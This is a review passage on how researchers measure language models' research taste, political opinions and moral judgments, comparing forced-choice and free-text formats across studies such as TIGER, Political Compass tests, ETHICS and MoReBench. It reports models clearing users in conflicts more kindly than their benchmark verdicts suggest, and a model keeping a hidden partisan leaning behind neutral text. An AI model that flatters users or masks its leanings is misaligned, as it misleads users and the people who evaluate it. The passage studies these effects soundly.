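Conference scores average over many reviewers, who may want different things. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, instead uses a single researcher's preferences as the answer key. Five models each wrote one idea for each of 400 real requests for research ideas. Five "researchers" then rated all 2,000 ideas. Only two were people, both PhD researchers, and the other three were the models GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

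For each rater, the team trained a separate reward model on the ratings for 320 requests. It then tested whether this model could put pairs of ideas for the other 80 requests in the order that the rater preferred. By also testing each reward model on the other raters' preferences, the team could see how personal the learned taste was. These are the results for the two people:

| Whose preferences | Model trained on that person | Trained on the other person | Trained on GPT-5.6 Terra | Trained on Claude Haiku 4.5 |
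|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.7% | 67.1% | 54.4% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 80.0% | 74.6% | 62.0% | 45.8% |

The reward model trained on a person's own ratings predicted them best, but the model trained on the other person's ratings came within two to six points, so most of what the models learned was taste the two people shared. The gap between people and language models is much larger, which is a reason for caution about using a model judge in place of a researcher. Some of that gap may arise because the reward models trained on language models' ratings were also given a literature review, while those trained on people's ratings were not.

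Gu and colleagues then used each rater's reward model to train a separate copy of the small model Qwen3-8B to produce ideas that rater would favor. The two human raters compared their own copy's ideas with GPT-4.1's, without knowing which was which. They preferred their copy's ideas in 19 and 17 of 30 pairs each. The total is 36 of 60, or 60%, with a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be luck. The three language models used as raters chose their own copies' ideas in 57% to 68% of 76 pairs each.

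Raters can show that the writing became personal, and not just better, only by comparing a writer trained for them with one trained for somebody else. The three language models made this comparison, and each chose its own writer more often, in 63% to 97% of cases. The two people did not make the comparison, so it is still unknown whether the writing became personal for them. General quality seems to have mattered more than personal taste. GPT-5.6 Terra preferred the full system to a version trained without general quality checks in 91% of pairs, but to a version trained without Terra's own preferences in only 67%.

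TIGER also includes a small test of whether choosing ideas well can replace writing them well. The untrained Qwen3-8B wrote eight ideas per request, and Terra's reward model chose the best. Terra preferred the trained writer's idea in 60 of 76 pairs, as often as when the untrained model wrote only one idea. Choosing among eight ideas therefore brought no visible gain, perhaps because none of them was very good.

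### Three meanings of taste

All these studies concern taste in research, but they would reward different answers. If taste means predicting results, for example, the proposal to fetch experts early is good when it beats the rival method on a speed benchmark. IdeaTaste gives the proposal no credit for its approach, because the community's paper solved the problem another way. In TIGER, its rating depends entirely on whether one particular researcher likes it, and that researcher may reasonably prefer solutions that don't change the model.

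A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. A model that has learned to favor the newest technique might predict leaderboards well but never suggest anything surprising. A model whose ideas closely resemble its research community's will propose what several groups are already doing, which is useful for anticipating competitors but a poor way to choose a project. A model whose ideas please one researcher may repeat that researcher's mistakes, and only carrying out the proposed studies could reveal them. Gu and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

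The standards also differ in how open they are to dispute. Two teams that use the same leaderboard will agree on which idea scored higher, but they may still disagree about whether the score matters. If the standard is one person's preferences, nobody else can dispute the answer key, but it may change when that person changes their mind. A community's papers give a fixed record for any given year, but the record covers only what researchers chose to do and omits good ideas that they all missed.

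## Political and moral questions: forced choice and free answers

Political opinion questions, such as whether the rich pay too much tax, have no answer key, unlike questions about which of two research ideas scored higher on a leaderboard. A model's answers to a set of opinion questions therefore add up to a political position instead of a number of correct answers. Many moral test questions do have an answer key, but people dispute whether its answers should count as correct. For both kinds of question, researchers also disagree about whether the option a model picks when forced to choose shows what it would write for someone who wanted its opinion or advice.

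### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire with 62 statements about the economy, society, religion and sex. The options are "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The answers place a person on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier papers that had given the test to language models. Ten of them had instructed the models to pick one of the four options.

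In January 2024 the team tested ten models, including versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. One of the statements was "Sex outside marriage is usually immoral." In the most forceful settings, the model saw the statement and four options, with an order to choose one and a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job. In these settings, GPT-3.5 (the November 2023 version) picked an option for 98.4% of the statements, and one version of Mistral 7B picked one for all of them. The GPT-4 models hardly ever picked one, however forceful the prompt was. The Llama 2 models picked an option when simply ordered to, but largely stopped doing so when the prompt added the warning.

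Small changes in wording also changed the picks. GPT-3.5 agreed with the statement about sex when the prompt asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when it asked for its "view". Across ten such rewordings, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. Rewording could shift either model's position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in the test's 2020 ratings.

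When the prompt kept the options but dropped the instruction to choose one, GPT-3.5 picked an option for only one of the 62 statements. The three other GPT models never did. Even Mistral, the most compliant model, gave no usable answer about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of these non-answers. The model wrote that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 of them, but refused to answer in only six. It argued both sides in 63 and one side in 22.

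Finally, the team removed the options and had GPT-3.5 and Mistral write about each statement, for example in a blog post or as a podcast guest. The prompt still told them to take a clear stance. GPT-4 then labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human ones for 99% of the Mistral texts in a sample and all the GPT-3.5 texts. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements when it had options but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote freely, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model changed in the other direction on any statement.

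That one-sided pattern looks more like a general tendency to disagree in free text than 19 separate changes of opinion. People labelled 79% of the sampled texts as disagreement. Röttger and colleagues report that the changes mostly moved the models to the right and towards the libertarian end, but if the models tend to disagree, the direction of the shift would depend on how the statements were worded. Only the choice items included the threat about the user's job, so the options were not the only difference between the formats. Free-text answers were slightly more stable under rewording, with contradictions on 13 statements for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral.

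Other teams disagree about the direction of the effect. According to a short review in *GYROval* (2026), one team found that models' survey answers become nearly random after correction for the order and labels of the options. Another found that cultural leanings get stronger without fixed options, and a third found models fairly consistent across the two formats.

### World Values Survey items in open text

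One way to separate an opinion from a habit of disagreeing is to test models on statements from both political sides. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They had GPT-4 write two more versions of each statement, one with the same meaning and one from the opposite political side. Eleven models from 2023 and early 2024 responded to every version three times under each of ten prompts, nine of which called for free text, giving 88,110 answers in total.

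A program then had to work out which side each answer took, a task called stance detection. It labelled answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For the statements from one political side, the bias is

*B* = (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D* + *N*)

where *A*, *D* and *N* are the numbers of agreeing, disagreeing and neutral answers. The overall score is (*B*_right − *B*_left)/2, which runs from −1 for a wholly left-wing model to 1 for a wholly right-wing one. Suppose a model agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20%, so that *B*_left is 0.5. It agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50%, so *B*_right is −0.2. Its score is (−0.2 − 0.5)/2 = −0.35.

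A model that disagrees with everything has −1 on both sides and scores 0, so its habit of disagreeing no longer counts as an opinion. Models that agree with everything or always stay neutral also score 0, so the score alone can't distinguish a balanced model from one that gives the same answer every time.

None of the models was clearly right-wing. Those trained to follow instructions leaned further left than the same models without that training, although GPT-4 was close to the centre. GPT-3.5 appeared more left-wing on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey. On cultural questions, the two questionnaires' rankings of the 11 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.6. If there were no ties, this means that 44 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings.

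Faulborn and colleagues illustrate the difference with two statements about state support. GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's help and that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The scoring counts these as opposite political positions, but many voters hold both. Some of the apparent inconsistency may therefore come from assigning each statement to one political side.

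The stance detector also makes mistakes. An off-the-shelf program did badly, so the team trained it on 1,320 answers that one of the researchers had labelled. They then discarded every answer on which it was less than 90% confident, about a third of the total. In the test sample that remained, people had labelled 55 answers as agreeing and 39 as disagreeing. The published error rates imply that the detector counted about 51 and 44, which reduces the lead for agreement from 16 answers to about 7. These errors partly cancel when they affect left-wing and right-wing statements equally. Discarding a third of the answers is more worrying, because answers that are hard to classify are probably often hedged.

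One of the ten prompts asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of free text. Its results differed from the average of the other prompts, but in no consistent direction. That is weak evidence about fixed options in general, since the study tried only one such prompt.

### Three explanations for a gap between formats

When a model picks "agree" but writes something else, the options may have imposed a stance that it wouldn't otherwise take. Or the free text may have let it hedge. Or the model's position may be the same both times, and whoever classified the text misread it. Each explanation predicts a different result if a researcher changes one thing:

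| Explanation | What to change | Result if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The options impose a stance | Add the option "no clear view", or reverse the statement | The picks shift, while the free answers keep the same position |
| Free text lets the model hedge | Tell the model to take a clear side in its free answer | The free answers move towards the forced picks |
| The reader misclassifies the text | Have several people read the same answers without seeing the picks | The gap shrinks, although the answers haven't changed |

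A good experiment would make all three changes on the same statements, because a difference in answers can have more than one cause. It would also repeat each prompt several times to measure how often the model's answer changes by chance.

By this standard, hedging and misreading explain few of the reversals on the Political Compass Test. The open prompts demanded a clear stance, GPT-3.5 avoided one in only 8.7% of its free answers, and the classifier was nearly perfect. The remaining possible explanations are the answer options, the instruction to choose one, and the blog and podcast settings, which may lead a writer to argue against the statement. Labels alone can have a large effect. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that replacing the neutral options A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of "no" answers in English by 31% to 203%, depending on the model,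 whereas people in surveys tend to err towards "yes".

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Mistral 7B was the most biased of three small models with fixed options and the least biased in free text. The paper warns that over-cautious reading of the free answers may have missed some bias, in which case misreading would explain part of the reversal.

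### Moral items with a label

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of labelled moral items, in 2020. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) describe it in *Incoherent by Design?* as covering justice, duties, virtues and common-sense morality. In an item of this kind, a model might read "I took an umbrella from the stand because it was raining" and have to say whether the act was wrong.

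If an item about taking an umbrella is labelled "wrong", its author has assumed that the umbrella belonged to somebody else, that reasonable people would agree once they knew the facts, and that a verdict means something without the reasons for it. A model that replies "Whose umbrella was it?" gets no credit. These assumptions are harmless for an unprovoked murder, which nearly everyone agrees is wrong, but much less safe for a dilemma that someone chose because people disagree about it.

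Researchers can use dilemmas without an agreed answer to compare how models choose, but the results depend on how they treat non-answers. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. With the original prompt, GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time and gave no usable answer 69% of the time, leaving 17% for no. If the non-answers are excluded, its rate of yes rises to 45%. With two other wordings, it said yes at least 99% of the time. In a version where saving the group means pushing someone off a bridge, changing the prompt raised o3's rate of yes from 5% to 43%.

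Some studies prevent non-answers. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) uses a prompt that allows only the replies A and B and forbids the model to begin with "As an AI language model". Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes fail, and repeated a question up to ten times until the model made a valid choice. Both methods produce complete tables, but the tables don't show how often the model would otherwise have declined to choose.

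Samway and colleagues also had the models explain their forced choices. The models appealed more to duties, such as protecting the vulnerable, when they explained before choosing, and more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved, when they explained afterwards.

### Everyday conflicts with and without verdict labels

People ask chatbots who was right in a quarrel more often than they ask about runaway trolleys. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B had to blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or say that they needed more information. The researchers then altered the post or the prompt and counted how often the verdict changed.

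| Change | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| None: the same prompt again | 8.3% |
| A trivial edit, such as a detail about the weather | 7.5% |
| An added remark that hints at who is to blame | 10.8% |
| The same events told from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after it | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No labels or instructions, so that the model just replies | 55.0% |

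Trivial edits changed no more verdicts than chance did. In individual cases, though, a single remark could have a large effect, and not always the expected one. In one post, a man had questioned whether his anxious girlfriend should drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models blamed no one when the post ended with a question, but three blamed him when it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead.

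van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the way of asking matters more than anything in the post. Their comparison exaggerates this somewhat. The figures for edits come from all the posts, and in over half of those the models blamed the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The figures for changes to the prompt come from 100 posts, selected so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. This sample contains more of the borderline cases, in which any change is likelier to alter the verdict.

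Even so, 55% is a large difference, and the published figures can be used to divide it roughly among the three explanations. In 21% of the free replies, the model gave no verdict, which almost never happened when it had labels to choose from. Hedging could therefore account for about 21 of the 55 points. Misreading probably accounts for some of the rest. A language model sorted the free replies into the five verdicts, and when two people did the same for 100 of them, they agreed on only 66%. Many of those 100 were deliberately hard cases, and agreement rose to 89% on the simpler question of whether the reply blamed the narrator.

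The remaining difference is probably a real change in behaviour. The models blamed the narrator alone in 38.2% of cases with labels and 9.2% without them. Without labels, they tended to reassure the writer and offer practical advice. Across all the prompt changes, verdicts shifted towards clearing the narrator more than four times as often as towards blaming them, although the sample started with unusually many blamed narrators. People who ask a model in a chat whether they behaved badly may therefore get a kinder answer than they would expect from its benchmark score.

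Reasoning at length didn't remove the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared the values behind models' answers in the two formats. They used 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman called Emma should disclose her health condition. Disclosure represents values such as honesty and courage, while silence represents privacy and independence. In the short format, the model chose an action, and Nair and Wang ranked the values with a rating system designed for team video games, treating each dilemma as a match between two teams of values. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those it valued most, and a value ranked higher the earlier it appeared.

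The forced-choice and long-answer rankings correlated only weakly in models from five families, all with fewer than ten billion parameters. But the rankings from long answers of different lengths also correlated weakly with each other, so much of the mismatch may not come from forced choice. The order of arguments is also a doubtful sign of preference, because a writer can open with the view they are about to reject, and a small model may not follow an instruction about order well.

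### Looking for contradictions in free answers

Researchers can check whether a model's moral answers are compatible with one another even when nobody can say which answer is right. Nokhiz and colleagues did this in August 2026 with four scenarios. In one, a woman with dementia wakes up every morning asking for her dead husband, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. For each scenario, the team wrote three prompts stressing duties, three stressing outcomes and three stressing character. GPT-OSS-20B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered all the prompts in free text.

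Gemini-based agents and human annotators translated each answer into formal logic, with symbols for what must, may and ought to be the case. The team compared the three answers from each group in pairs and counted contradictions. The headline rate of 78% comes from the dementia scenario with prompts about duty, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. Across all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted for prompts about duty and 7 of 36 for prompts about outcomes.

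Some of these contradictions may not be real. One duty prompt describes the lie as a breach of the duty to be truthful and asks whether this is morally correct. Another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following and asks whether that is morally correct. Since the prompts ask about opposite actions, a consistent person could well answer them differently.

The translation can also create conflicts. Llama wrote in reply to one prompt that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in reply to the other that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, with long-term consequences in mind. The researchers turned both sentences into "if and only if" statements and counted a conflict because the two conditions weren't identical. Most readers would take the sentences as two loose descriptions of the same view. This is an unusually clear example of the misreading explanation,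 because the translation replaced loose sentences with exact logical symbols.

### How to score moral reasoning

A benchmark can also score the reasoning and leave the verdict open. MoReBench, from 2025, has 500 public dilemmas, each with a list of criteria written by philosophers. A model writes an analysis of each dilemma, and a model judge checks the analysis against each criterion. Strong models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria, which looked like evidence that they reason poorly about morality.

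Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argued in June that the scoring was at fault. They first object that the philosophers and the models had different tasks. The philosophers listed everything a good analysis might include, while the models wrote essays, which have to leave things out. When models also wrote lists of criteria, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, compared with 70.9% for its essays. The models' lists also contained many points missing from the philosophers' lists, often about separating facts from assumptions or suggesting practical steps.

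They also object that many criteria were too narrow. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include, without favouring one line of argument. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the 11,450 criteria broke this rule, often by combining two requirements, and rewrote them. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked the new versions. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

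Both objections are reasonable, but the new results also have a problem. The lists from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points, and those from Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 83.6%. Their essays had scored 53.5 and 71.9 respectively. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that small models know the relevant considerations but fail to show it in essays. The results could equally mean that listing considerations is easy and that the hard part is deciding which ones matter in a given case. Under the revised criteria, essays by the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and those by GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, so the criteria barely distinguish between the two models.

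Loosening a criterion nearly always raises scores, so the rise alone can't show that the old criteria were too strict. Scoring philosophers' essays against other philosophers' criteria would give better evidence, but nobody has done this. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a score of 70 is better or worse than a human expert's. Zhu and Lazar recommend giving people and models the same task and accepting more than one reasonable line of reasoning about a case.

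### The case for forced choice

Survey researchers have decades of human answers to fixed options, so a model that picks from the same options can be compared with the people of a given country or party. No comparable archive of essays exists. Fixed options also make very large studies possible. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, collected more than 260 million answers to the Political Compass Test from seven open models, each of which played up to 200,000 invented characters. They accept that the format loses detail, but free text on that scale would have been too expensive.

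A stronger argument is that balanced prose can hide a leaning. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) used scenarios about selfish and generous behaviour. In a pilot, every model chose the "balanced" option every time, so the test couldn't distinguish between them, and the researchers removed that option. Survey designers also have to decide whether to offer a middle answer.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) shows that a model can retain a political leaning internally even when it writes neutral text. Before alignment training, which teaches a model to behave as its developers want, Llama 3.1 8B completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster". After the training, it described the policy neutrally. But the internal pattern that separates Republican from Democratic language remained, and amplifying it could bring back partisan text.

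Tam doesn't conclude that forced choice reveals a model's true leaning. A model that has to agree or disagree can't say that there are arguments on both sides, and its choice may depend on how the question is worded. On this view, the left-wing lean that many studies report could be a product of the format. Röttger and colleagues similarly argue that if a model takes sides only when forced to, the side it takes is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Comparisons with humans are also limited, since a person's answer seldom reverses when "thoughts" is changed to "view", and the order of options can also sway a model. A forced-choice score may replicate well with one fixed prompt and still leave the model's position ambiguous.

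Researchers could test whether a forced pick exposes a hidden leaning. Röttger and colleagues read 100 non-answers and found that the model argued for only one side in 22 of them and denied having an opinion in nearly all of them. If forced picks reveal a real leaning, they should usually match the side the model argues for when nobody makes it choose. The team has published its data, so the comparison would need little more than a larger sample of one-sided answers and a few careful readers.
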